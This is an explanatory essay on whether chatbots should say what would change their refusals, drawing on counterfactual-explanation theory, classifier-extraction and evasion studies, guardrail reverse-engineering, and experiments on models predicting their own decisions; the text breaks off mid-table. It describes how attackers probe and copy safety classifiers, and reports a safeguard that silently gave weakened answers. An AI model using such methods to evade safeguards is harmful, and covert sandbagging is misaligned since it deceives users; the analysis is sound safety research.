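# Does asking a model what would change its refusal help attackers?

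## Refusals, counterfactual explanations and the case for withholding them

When an AI chatbot refuses a request, the user can ask what would have to be different for it to help. Suppose someone uploads blood test results and the safety sheet for a solvent they handle at work, and asks whether the solvent could explain a raised liver enzyme. The chatbot refuses. The user asks what would have changed that, and the chatbot replies that it would have answered a general question about what the raised enzyme means if the question hadn't mentioned the solvent. The user opens a new conversation, pastes in only the test results, asks the general question and gets a useful answer.

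The example is invented but plausible. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it knowingly blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists reading lab results among the everyday tasks that should be blocked far less often after an update that August. Most people who ask what would change a refusal presumably want what the user in the example wanted. But someone seeking help with a weapon can ask the same question, and the reply might tell them how to word their next attempt. Whether a model should answer depends on how useful the answer is to each kind of user.

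### Who made the decision

A refusal is a decision by a model or its safety filter not to do all or part of what a user asks. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, the instructions to human raters also count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted, or if it dwells on risks and never addresses the request.

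Sometimes the model itself refuses. In its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that "require refusal or safe completion". In other cases the decision comes from a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic describes its guardrails as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a restricted task, or when the model produces something harmful. Software developers can tell the two kinds of refusal apart because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guardrail's refusal arrives with a machine-readable code, while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that safety filters act as a barrier but "don't directly influence the model's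 behavior".

It matters whether the model or a guardrail refused the solvent question, because the guardrail is a separate system and the model, which cannot see how it works, can only guess at its reasons. If the model itself refused, the cause is at least somewhere in the network that the user goes on to question, though the model may not be able to report it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that after some blocks the conversation moves to a less capable model and stays there until the user switches back. A user who then asks what would have changed the decision is asking a model that had no part in it, about a classifier that guards a different model. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. In the solvent example, the safety sheet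 may have triggered the classifier. If so, the second attempt worked because the file was gone, and the model's advice about the wording was wrong even though the user got an answer after following it.

### What a counterfactual explanation is

The model's reply about the solvent is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard account, in the context of automated decisions under European data protection law. In its example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The general form is that the system returned outcome p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything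 else had stayed the same.

Such a statement is appealing largely because it describes the applicant's circumstances without explaining the inside of the algorithm. Wachter and colleagues built a small demonstration network that predicts law students' grades from three facts about them. Even that network has 941 weights, and listing them would help nobody.

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the decision on it, and d for some measure of the distance between two inputs. The ideal counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision:

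$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

To find it by computer, Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into a single objective, with y′ for the outcome they want:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a candidate for its distance from the wanted outcome, and the second for its distance from the original. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the outcome is close enough to y′.

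The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance function d. With plain squared distance, the law school network produced a counterfactual in which one student had a grade-point average of −1.6. This happened because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in a grade average added little to the distance. Scaling each variable by its spread fixed the problem.

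A chatbot's input is text, so a counterfactual is an edit to that text. In a sample exchange from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model has classified a film review as negative and is asked to change it as little as possible to make it positive. The model replaces "dull, predictable" with "engaging, enjoyable" and also changes the rest of the sentence, though a smaller edit would probably have been enough.

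It is hard to show that an edit to a text is the smallest one that would change a model's decision, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Defining a distance between two texts is easy enough, but proving that no smaller edit would work means searching an unlimited number of texts. The researchers avoided this problem by testing models on small tables of data, each with fewer than 2,000 possible entries, so they could run every entry and see exactly where the decision changed.

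A system's decision boundary is the line between the inputs it refuses and the inputs it answers. A counterfactual is valid if it flips the decision when tried in a fresh conversation. Mayne and colleagues insist on a fresh one because the first decision can bias the second if it is still in view. A counterfactual is minimal if it changes the input no more than the flip requires. If the bank lends to anyone with an income of £45,000 or more, "You would have got the loan at £45,000" is both valid and minimal. A figure of £100,000 would be valid but far from minimal, and £40,000 would not be valid.

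A real system's boundary is less tidy than the bank's. Language models do not always give the same output to the same input, so near the boundary the result can vary, although the region where this happens can be narrow. When Mayne and colleagues reworded one prediction task 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B changed its predictions only in a narrow region. Boundaries also change over time. The August 2026 update to Fable 5 cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so a counterfactual that was accurate in July could well have been out of date a month later.

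Anthropic deliberately places the boundary some way into harmless territory, as a safety margin, and blocks requests in that margin even though they are very likely benign. An honest user with a good purpose may still need to reword a request that falls there.

### Reasons, reasoning traces and searched edits

Three other things are easily confused with a counterfactual explanation. One is a stated reason. When a guardrail blocks a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, the developer receives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-line explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the example that the request "could enable cyber harm". This identifies the subject that triggered the block, but not the part of the request responsible or any change that would help. Benign security work can trigger the same category, so "stay off the subject" would be bad advice for many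 of the people blocked.

A reasoning trace is the working that some models write out before they answer. It records, more or less faithfully, how the model reached its decision on the request it was given, and it does not have to mention any other request. Anthropic's classifiers block prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning verbatim, but Anthropic gives "why did you do that?" as an example of a question they do not block. Asking what would have changed a refusal seems more like that question than like a request for the trace.

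A program can also find such edits by search. It swaps key words in the input, tests each version on the system, and stops when the decision flips. The resulting edit is known to work because the program has tried it, whereas a model's own answer is untested. Search also doesn't require the model to explain its decision. It requires only the ability to send inputs to a trained model and see the outputs, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls query access.

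Attackers were using counterfactuals before anyone thought of them as explanations. Researchers who fool image classifiers look for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, and Wachter and colleagues observe that this is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

The overlap extends to chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. NIST's glossary describes it as an attack that gets around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusals, to enable misuse. A jailbreak made by reworking a refused request is therefore also a valid counterfactual for that request. Like the person with the blood test, the person with the jailbreak has changed an input and reversed a decision, but in the jailbreak's case the system should have refused the new input too.

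### The argument for withholding

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, they listed the fear of gaming among companies' reasons for not explaining their algorithms. Gaming means changing the input so that the decision flips while the thing it is supposed to track stays the same. They still recommended giving these explanations for both favorable and unfavorable decisions. But a bank that explains too much risks some bad loans, while the maker of a highly capable AI model risks more serious harm.

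In 2026, Anthropic acted on a version of the withholding argument, then reversed course within days after loud criticism. It had launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against requests for help in building advanced language models. Users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, by the blogger Willison (2026), reproduces the statement in which the company explained its original reasoning: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company said that hiding the safeguards had let it ship sooner, but called this "the wrong tradeoff".

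The episode is only weak evidence about counterfactual explanations. Hiding a refusal is far harsher than declining to explain what would change it, since a user who does not know about the refusal cannot ask about it. Anthropic instead promised a visible refusal with a reason, which is still not a counterfactual explanation.

Spelled out in full, the case for withholding has five premises:

1. The answer reveals more about the decision boundary than the refusal does.
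2. The model's answer is true, in the sense that the counterfactual it gives is valid.
3. Attackers succeed more often with the answer than without it.
4. An attacker can make the change that the answer names without giving up the harmful aim.
5. The harm that withholding prevents outweighs what honest users lose.

The conclusion, that models should not give such answers, rests directly on the claim that attackers do better with them (premise 3) and the claim that this outweighs the cost to everyone else (premise 5). As a rough sum, withholding pays when

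$$A \cdot \Delta p \cdot H \; > \; U \cdot L$$

where A is the number of attackers who ask, Δp is the rise in an attacker's chance of getting the harmful answer, H is the harm from one success, U is the number of honest users who ask, and L is what each of them loses. The chance in question is what researchers call the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful answer. The fair comparison for Δp is with attackers who get a bare refusal and the same number of tries, because a bare refusal does not make anyone give up.

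The remaining premises are there to explain why Δp should be above zero. A good direct measurement of Δp would make them unnecessary. Without one they carry the argument, and it can fail at any of them. If the answer adds little to what an attacker learns from the refusal and its category, or from a few cheap experiments, then Δp is close to zero however accurate the model is. (Many answers put together might still help someone build a copy of the classifier, which is known as model extraction.)

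If a model's counterfactual explanations are only sometimes correct, the case for withholding them weakens less than one might expect. An attacker can test each explanation with a single message and discard the ones that fail, so a model that is right one time in five may still be worth asking. Testing is not always free, since Anthropic charges for refusals in certain categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. If the explanations are no better than chance, neither attackers nor honest users lose anything useful when they are withheld. A provider might still withhold them for a reason unrelated to attackers, which is to stop its model from misleading people.

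The premise about the harmful aim makes validity and minimality relevant to security. A counterfactual helps an attacker only if the edit is large enough to avoid a refusal but small enough to keep the harmful purpose. If the edit is too small, the model refuses again. An edit that is much larger than necessary may be valid only because it removes everything dangerous from the request, so the attacker gets a harmless answer. If only some counterfactuals meet both conditions, the argument supports withholding only those. A model could withhold counterfactuals that name a change of wording and share those that name a change in what the user is trying to do.

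The case for withholding also depends on the subject of the request. To use made-up numbers, if a thousand honest users ask for every attacker who does, and the answer raises the attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, then withholding it is justified only if one successful attack does more than 50,000 times as much harm as one honest user suffers from not getting the answer. The harm from a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, while the harm from a rude limerick would fall far below it. When Δp is small, the case for withholding may therefore hold for a few dangerous subjects but not as a general rule for refusals.

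## What a counterfactual reveals that a refusal does not

The case for withholding counterfactual explanations rests on the assumption that they reveal more about a model's decision boundary than a refusal alone does. For simple classifiers, anyone can confirm this with arithmetic, and a counterfactual sometimes reveals hundreds of times as much. It is less clear how much of this difference remains for chatbots.

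### One score and one threshold

Suppose a system gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses any request that scores above 0.5, a threshold the attacker doesn't know. The attacker's request scores 0.8, so the system refuses it. Even this bare refusal reveals that the threshold is below 0.8.

Suppose also that the attacker can write a request with any score they choose. They try 0.4 and get an answer, so the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.8. They try 0.6 and get a refusal, then 0.5 and get an answer, which leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.6. Each reply halves the range, and after ten queries it is 0.8/2¹⁰, or about 0.0008, wide. In general, shrinking a range of width G to a width of η takes

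$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{G}{\eta} \right\rceil$$

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. No other way of choosing the queries has a better worst case, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a study of how spammers and others can get past detectors.

Now suppose the system adds an exact minimal counterfactual to its refusal, stating that it would have answered at a score of 0.5. The attacker immediately learns the threshold. A single query could have shown that a request at 0.5 gets an answer. The attacker saves queries by also learning that the system refuses every request between 0.5 and 0.8.

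A counterfactual that is valid but far from minimal does not pinpoint the threshold. If the system refused a request that scored 0.8 and replied that it would have answered at 0.3, the attacker would know only that the threshold is somewhere between the two. Sending a request with a score of 0.3 would have shown the same thing, which is why releasing only examples far from the boundary is appealing. In an intermediate case, the attacker knows that the system's counterfactuals always fall within 0.05 of the threshold. Each one then gives as much information as four queries, because four halvings shrink a range of 0.8 to 0.05.

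### Many features at once

Most classifiers use more than one number. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Many spam filters work this way, with words as the features.

Let x be the list of d numbers, or features, that describes a request, w the list of their weights, and b a constant. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get w·x, and refuses when w·x + b is above zero. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b equals zero. It is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and flat with any number of features.

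The nearest counterfactual x′ is the point on the boundary closest to x, by ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and for this surface the direction at right angles is w. So x′ = x − tw for some number t. Since x′ lies on the boundary,

$$w \cdot (x - t w) + b = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{|w|^2},$$

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The nearest counterfactual is therefore

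$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{|w|^2} \, w.$$

The attacker sees x and x′ but not w or b. That is enough. The difference x − x′ is a multiple of w, so it gives the tilt of the boundary, and x′ is a point that the boundary passes through. Only one flat surface has that tilt and contains that point. It consists of every z for which

$$(x - x') \cdot z = (x - x') \cdot x',$$

and the refused side is the one that x is on.

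For example, suppose the weights are 3 and 4, b is −5, and the refused request is (3, 4). The total is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and |w|² is 25, so t is 0.8 and the counterfactual is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker subtracts the counterfactual from the original request to get (2.4, 3.2) and writes the equation 2.4z₁ + 3.2z₂ = 4. This is the true boundary, 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 5, with both sides multiplied by 0.8.

An attacker who sees only verdicts needs many more queries. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how to estimate a linear classifier's weights by searching along one feature at a time for the value at which the decision flips. If each search takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a relative error of ε, a classifier with d features takes roughly d·log₂(1/ε). With 100 features and an error of 1%, that is about 660 queries, plus a few to get started. The gap is so wide because this counterfactual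 gives 100 numbers at once, and specifying each one to one part in a hundred takes about 6.6 yes-or-no verdicts.

The one-query result depends on how the system measures distance. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that a single exact counterfactual is enough to recover a linear boundary for any distance that is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no sharp corners. Some common distances do have corners, such as the sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature. With that distance, the nearest counterfactual to (3, 4) in the example is (3, −1), which changes only the feature with the larger weight. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and which weight is larger, but not the ratio between the two. Otto and colleagues showed that d + 1 well-chosen counterfactual queries are enough in such cases, which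 is 101 for a classifier with 100 features, still far fewer than 660. They also studied robust counterfactuals, which must remain valid after any small disturbance and so lie slightly past the boundary. An attacker who knows the size of that margin needs only twice as many queries, because each counterfactual needs an ordinary query to go with it.

Curved boundaries are harder to recover. For any smooth boundary, the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual still meets the boundary at a right angle, as Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*. Each counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a small flat patch, and the attacker can piece the boundary together from many patches. If the region of favorable decisions is convex, so that its surface has no dents, the average error after n counterfactuals shrinks at least as fast as

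$$n^{-2/(d-1)}.$$

With three features, this means that doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the error. With 101 features, the same formula guarantees half the error only after 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many counterfactuals. When Dissanayake and Dutta tested the formula on artificial spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than predicted. Even so, the one-query result for flat boundaries does not carry over to complicated boundaries in many dimensions, which can stay mostly hidden after a great many exact counterfactuals.

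### Copying classifiers in practice

One counterfactual may reveal little about a complicated classifier, but an attacker can collect hundreds. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) published the first study of this kind of attack, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. They trained small neural networks on three public datasets. Adult Income holds US census records from 1994, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. COMPAS holds records of offenders in Florida, used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Default Credit holds records of credit card users in Taiwan, used to predict who will miss payments.

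The simulated attacker sent each network between 100 and 1,000 inputs, received a verdict and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on all of them. The researchers judged the copy by its fidelity, the share of new inputs on which it agreed with the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on verdicts alone, using many more queries. The results below are for an attacker who knows the network's design and has data similar to its training data.

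| Dataset | Verdicts only | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 89.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.4% (1,192 queries) | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Default Credit | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

The large gap in the table probably overstates the advantage of counterfactuals, because the copies trained on verdicts alone were suspiciously bad. On Adult Income, that copy predicted people's actual income bracket correctly 76% of the time. A program that put everyone in the lower bracket would have done as well, since about 76% of the people in the dataset are in it. On COMPAS, fidelity from verdicts alone rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker tried several network designs and kept the best. A more careful attacker could probably have got more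 out of 8,059 verdicts.

The copy's fidelity also depends on what else the attacker knows. When the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was in Adult Income, 1,000 queries still gave a fidelity of about 93%. Fidelity fell to between 84% and 86% when the attacker knew nothing about the data and sent random inputs. Copies also improved when each query returned several different counterfactuals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes this as a direct tension, because an honest user would also want varied options.

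#### The boundary-shift problem

A copy trained on counterfactuals tends to put the boundary in the wrong place. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker gives a learning program two examples, the refused request at 0.8 and a counterfactual at 0.49 that the system would answer. Nothing in these examples favors either side, so the program draws its boundary about halfway between them, near 0.65. The real boundary is right next to the counterfactual, so the copy will accept requests at 0.6 that the real system refuses.

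*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects for this by also asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. In the example, that might be a request at 0.51, just on the refused side. A copy trained on the pair 0.49 and 0.51 puts its boundary at about 0.50. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy a linear classifier perfectly, since the midpoint of the pair lies on the boundary and the line between the two points gives the boundary's tilt.

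The tests of DualCF used two artificial datasets and three real ones: two on consumer credit, with about 20,000 and 10,000 records, and one on Boston house prices, with 506. Averaged over 100 runs, copies trained with DualCF agreed with the original model more often than copies trained with the other methods when queries were few. Aïvodji and colleagues' method also did better than using verdicts alone. But the differences between the methods shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough verdicts will also train a good copy. DualCF also uses two counterfactuals per starting input, while Aïvodji and colleagues' method uses one.

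A service could block DualCF by explaining only unfavorable decisions. A bank has little reason to tell successful applicants what would have lost them the loan, and a chatbot that has just answered a question has little reason to volunteer what would have made it refuse, though a user can still ask. Dissanayake and Dutta got around this restriction by training the copy to treat counterfactuals as points close to the boundary rather than as ordinary accepted inputs. With 400 queries, this raised fidelity on realistic inputs from 91% to 94% on Adult Income, from 92% to 96% on COMPAS, from 89% to 99% on a credit card dataset and from 91% to 96% on a home equity loan dataset.

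#### How close the counterfactuals have to be

In the threshold example, minimality saved nine queries out of ten. It seems to matter less for copies that an attacker trains on hundreds of examples. Dissanayake and Dutta used the home equity data to compare several methods of generating counterfactuals, most of which often produced examples well inside the accepted region. With 200 queries, their attack's fidelity on realistic inputs was 95% or 96% for all but one method. The exception, which was designed to produce realistic examples, gave 82%.

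Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found that the attacks of Aïvodji and Wang worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. They attributed this to the approximate counterfactuals being more spread out.

Exact counterfactuals are most useful when the attacker wants a perfect copy. Khouna and colleagues used them to reconstruct decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about single features, and random forests, which combine many trees. Their copies matched the originals on every possible input. For single trees, they needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method, which used no counterfactuals but required knowing which branch of the tree each input ended up in. But their attacker can name any region of inputs and receive the nearest counterfactual inside it. Magara, Zhang and colleagues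 state in *CUTPURSE* (2026) that deployed explanation services rarely allow this.

*CUTPURSE* also suggests that explanations are not always the reason a copy succeeds. It studied an existing attack that used two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, neither of which produces counterfactuals. Both tools rank the features that mattered most to a decision, and LIME also reports ranges of feature values. Across six datasets, the rankings gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The ranges raised fidelity by as much as 41 percentage points, but they described the background data and not the classifier, so attackers could work out equivalent ranges from their own data. On classifiers with continuous features, an improved attack that used no explanations beat the original attack with explanations by 7 points.

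That attack assumed that the classifier returns probabilities and that the attacker knows what type of model it is. The result doesn't transfer directly to counterfactuals, because the nearest counterfactual does depend on the classifier. But the improved attack included a search for the boundary between inputs with opposite verdicts, using the same halving that found the threshold of 0.5. So if an attacker can freely query a fixed classifier, a counterfactual mostly saves queries that the attacker could have made anyway.

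Needing fewer queries can still help an attacker, because services often charge by the query and watch for unusual traffic. A few hundred queries are easier to hide than several thousand. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their queries don't depend on earlier replies, so an attacker could spread them over many accounts that each look ordinary.

### Copying a classifier and getting past it

Most people who want to get round a refusal want one harmful answer, so they need a single request that gets through, not a copy of the classifier. Lowd and Meek built their analysis on this difference. Their adversary starts with an ideal message, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and every change weakens it. The adversary looks for the message that gets past the filter with the least weakening. For a refused request, the equivalent loss is how much of the harmful purpose the attacker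 has to give up.

An attacker can sometimes evade a filter that would be infeasible to extract. Lowd and Meek considered linear filters whose features are the presence or absence of words. Working out whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet if every change counts equally, an attacker can always find an accepted message with at most twice the fewest changes needed, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the number of words. Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers for which either the accepted or the refused region is convex. Mapping the boundary of such a classifier can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding an accepted input nearly as close as possible to the original does not, provided distance is the sum of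 the changes to each feature.

So the extraction experiments are only indirect evidence for withholding counterfactuals. They measure how well an attacker can predict thousands of decisions, but the harm usually comes from a single wrong decision.

An evader also has less to gain from a counterfactual than the extraction results suggest, at least when there is only one score. In the threshold example, the attacker got an answer with their first query, at 0.4. The counterfactual would have let them keep the request at 0.5, closer to what they originally wanted, but that advantage disappeared after a few more queries.

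A counterfactual helps an attacker more when the classifier has many features. An attacker who knows one accepted request can still find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between that request and the refused one, which takes about ten queries however many features there are. But that point may be far from the original request. Suppose the attacker knows that the earlier classifier, with weights 3 and 4, accepts (−5, 4). Moving from (3, 4) towards that point, they cross the boundary after a distance of about 6.7, while the nearest counterfactual is only 4 away. With 100 features, an attacker who sets off in a random direction and does reach the boundary will typically have moved at least ten times as far as necessary, and may have lost most of what they wanted from the request.

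Lowd and Meek's own experiment shows how many queries it can take to do better with verdicts alone. They trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could see only whether a message got through. The spammer started with an accepted email and had to find an accepted message as close as possible to the original spam. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the spammer could change. In most of the successful runs, the final message was at most 17% further from the original spam than the closest possible one. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a first word that made a difference. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they note that a spammer with some knowledge of the field would need far fewer queries. An exact minimal counterfactual,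 using the spammer's own measure of distance, would have supplied the closest message in a single reply.

A counterfactual is minimal by the system's measure of distance, which may not reflect what the attacker cares about. If that measure gives every word equal weight, the smallest edit that gets a spam message past the filter might remove the product's name. The message would then get through but fail to sell the product.

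A copy can still help an attacker, who can test thousands of rewordings on it without the provider seeing them or charging for them. But copying a guardrail may not require counterfactuals. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the guardrails of three commercial chatbots for under $85 in usage fees, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92. However, they had the target systems score candidate answers, which reveals more than a plain verdict does.

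### From numbers to language

A chatbot's refusals differ from these examples in ways that affect both sides of the comparison, the counterfactual and the attacker's own queries.

People have no agreed measure of distance between two texts, so it isn't clear what the "nearest" counterfactual to a question is. The formula for finding it subtracts one input from another, and there is no generally accepted way to subtract sentences. Software can turn sentences into lists of numbers and compare those, but different programs give different distances, and a chatbot that suggests a small change isn't minimizing any of them. Deleting "solvent" from the question about the liver enzyme changes only one word, but it also changes what the question is about. A complete paraphrase might change every word and keep the meaning. For Otto and colleagues, switching between two standard distances alone raised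 the number of queries from 1 to 101.

This takes away much of what made the exact counterfactual informative. The attacker in the threshold example learned that the system would answer at 0.5 and that it would refuse everything closer to the original request. A chatbot that suggests dropping the solvent from the question gives the user one request that may work. The user doesn't learn whether other small changes, such as explaining why they are asking, would work too.

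A counterfactual of this kind may save a chatbot attacker more than the single query that the threshold example suggests. In that example, the attacker could always choose a sensible next query. A chatbot user sees no risk score, can't write a request that is known to score 0.4, and has no obvious halfway point between two sentences. The attacker therefore can't search by halving and has to guess at rewordings.

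One rough measure of a counterfactual's value to an attacker is the number of guesses it saves. If one in twenty of the attacker's own rewordings would get a useful harmful answer, they need twenty tries on average, and a counterfactual that reliably works saves about nineteen of them. If half the rewordings would succeed, it saves about one. The same counterfactual therefore helps a clumsy attacker facing a strong safeguard far more than a skilled attacker facing a weak one. Which case is typical depends on how often real attackers succeed without help, and that has to be measured.

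The theoretical results also assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same decision on the same input. A chatbot's input is the whole context, which can include earlier messages, attached files and instructions from the company that runs the service, and its decision can vary between attempts even when the input is the same. A counterfactual from one conversation may fail in another, and a hundred of them from different conversations don't map a single boundary the way a hundred counterfactuals from a loan model do. This should make extraction harder, but it matters less to an evader, who can test the suggestion in a new conversation.

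In one respect, though, language can reveal more than numbers. The point (0.6, 0.8) describes a single input, and an attacker needs geometry to learn anything more from it. A sentence such as "I would have answered if you hadn't mentioned the solvent" reads like a rule, and the user may apply it to the next question and to other chemicals. Such a rule is more specific than a category like "bio", and if it is true, it could be more useful to an attacker than any number of separate examples. But it could be wrong, since the chatbot hasn't tested it.

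## Whether models know what would change their refusals

A chatbot that tells a user what would have changed its refusal is predicting how it would respond to a request it hasn't received. Premise 2 of the case for withholding such answers is that these predictions are true. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by asking models to edit refused requests and then submitting the edited versions. The closest evidence comes from studies in which models explain other kinds of decisions or predict whether they will refuse.

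### Asking models to flip their own decisions

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced the basic test. A model classifies a text, edits it to change the classification, and then classifies the edited version.

Mayne and colleagues ran a more exact version on their small tables of data, where they could see the whole decision boundary. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three tasks. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area, number of rooms and number of floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from four medical facts. The predictions didn't need to be correct, because the models then had to explain their own decisions, not the real world.

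After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the opposite answer. Sometimes they asked for any revision that would work. Sometimes they asked for the smallest one, and told the model how they would measure its size. The averages for the seven models were very different:

| Task | Valid when asked for any change | Valid when asked for the smallest change | Exact minimum found when asked for it |
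|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 14% |

No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task.

When the models could make any change, they usually made one much larger than necessary. On a scale where 1 is the full span of the table, o3's edits exceeded the smallest one that would have worked by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to make a house expensive, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four floors. That counterfactual is valid, but anyone could have suggested it without knowing anything about o3. The equivalent for a refused request is advice to ask about something harmless.

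When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. The edits that worked were very close to minimal (o3's were within about 0.02 on average), but mainly because the original data was already near the boundary. Most users who ask what would have to be different don't ask for the smallest change, so they will probably get an answer that works but changes more than necessary.

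Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. In all 1,000 trials, o3 picked out the nearest of four alternatives, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, at least for the best models. An unstable boundary doesn't explain them either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of that task.

The models may not have been predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model that writes out its working, and found that it treated the boundary as some other system's and never considered what it would answer itself. Step-by-step instructions to do so raised its validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

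### Whether larger models do better

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports more favorable results. It tested ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were judging whether a film review is positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

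Much of this disagreement comes from the range of model sizes tested. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the text study happened below that size. With the simplest prompt, the validity of the Llama models' edits to film reviews rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. The Qwen models rose from 17% at 1.5 billion to 92% at 32 billion and 94% at 72 billion. The larger Llama models did keep improving on the sentence task, where validity rose from 65% at 8 billion to 87% at 70 billion. But the average gain of 12 points per doubling in size mostly reflects small models, so it is weak evidence about whether the next large model will be better at predicting what would change its answers.

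The tasks also differ in how much self-knowledge they require. Film reviews contain words with obvious opposites, and changing "dull" to "engaging" would change almost any reader's verdict. Making that edit requires an understanding of reviews but almost no self-knowledge. For the tables, a model has to identify the age or floor area at which its own answer changes.

Finally, the two studies measure minimality differently. The text study measured how much of the original text survived, on a scale where 1 means no change. The largest models scored between 0.75 and 0.92, so they kept most of the wording. But swapping two or three words can turn a hostile review into an enthusiastic one, which is far past the point where the classification flips. Mayne and colleagues measured the distance past that point. The edits in the text study may have overshot just as badly without its measure showing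 it.

The same applies to refusals, since deleting one dangerous word is a small edit with a large effect. A model could have high validity on refused requests just by recognizing what makes them dangerous, but its suggestions would be of little use to an attacker.

A convincing explanation is also a poor guide to whether the suggested edit will work. In one version of the text study, the models first listed the words responsible for their decision and then edited only those. Their edits were generally smaller, and the edited words overlapped more with those human readers had marked as important, but validity did not consistently improve. Models also had to give a rationale first in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), where validity on two tasks ranged from 19% to 84% depending on the model.

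### Predicting refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. The experiment used 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The models first predicted whether they would refuse each request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

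The table shows how often the predictions were right. The last two columns cover requests that the model refused in some wordings and answered in others.

| Model | All requests | Mostly answered | Mostly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
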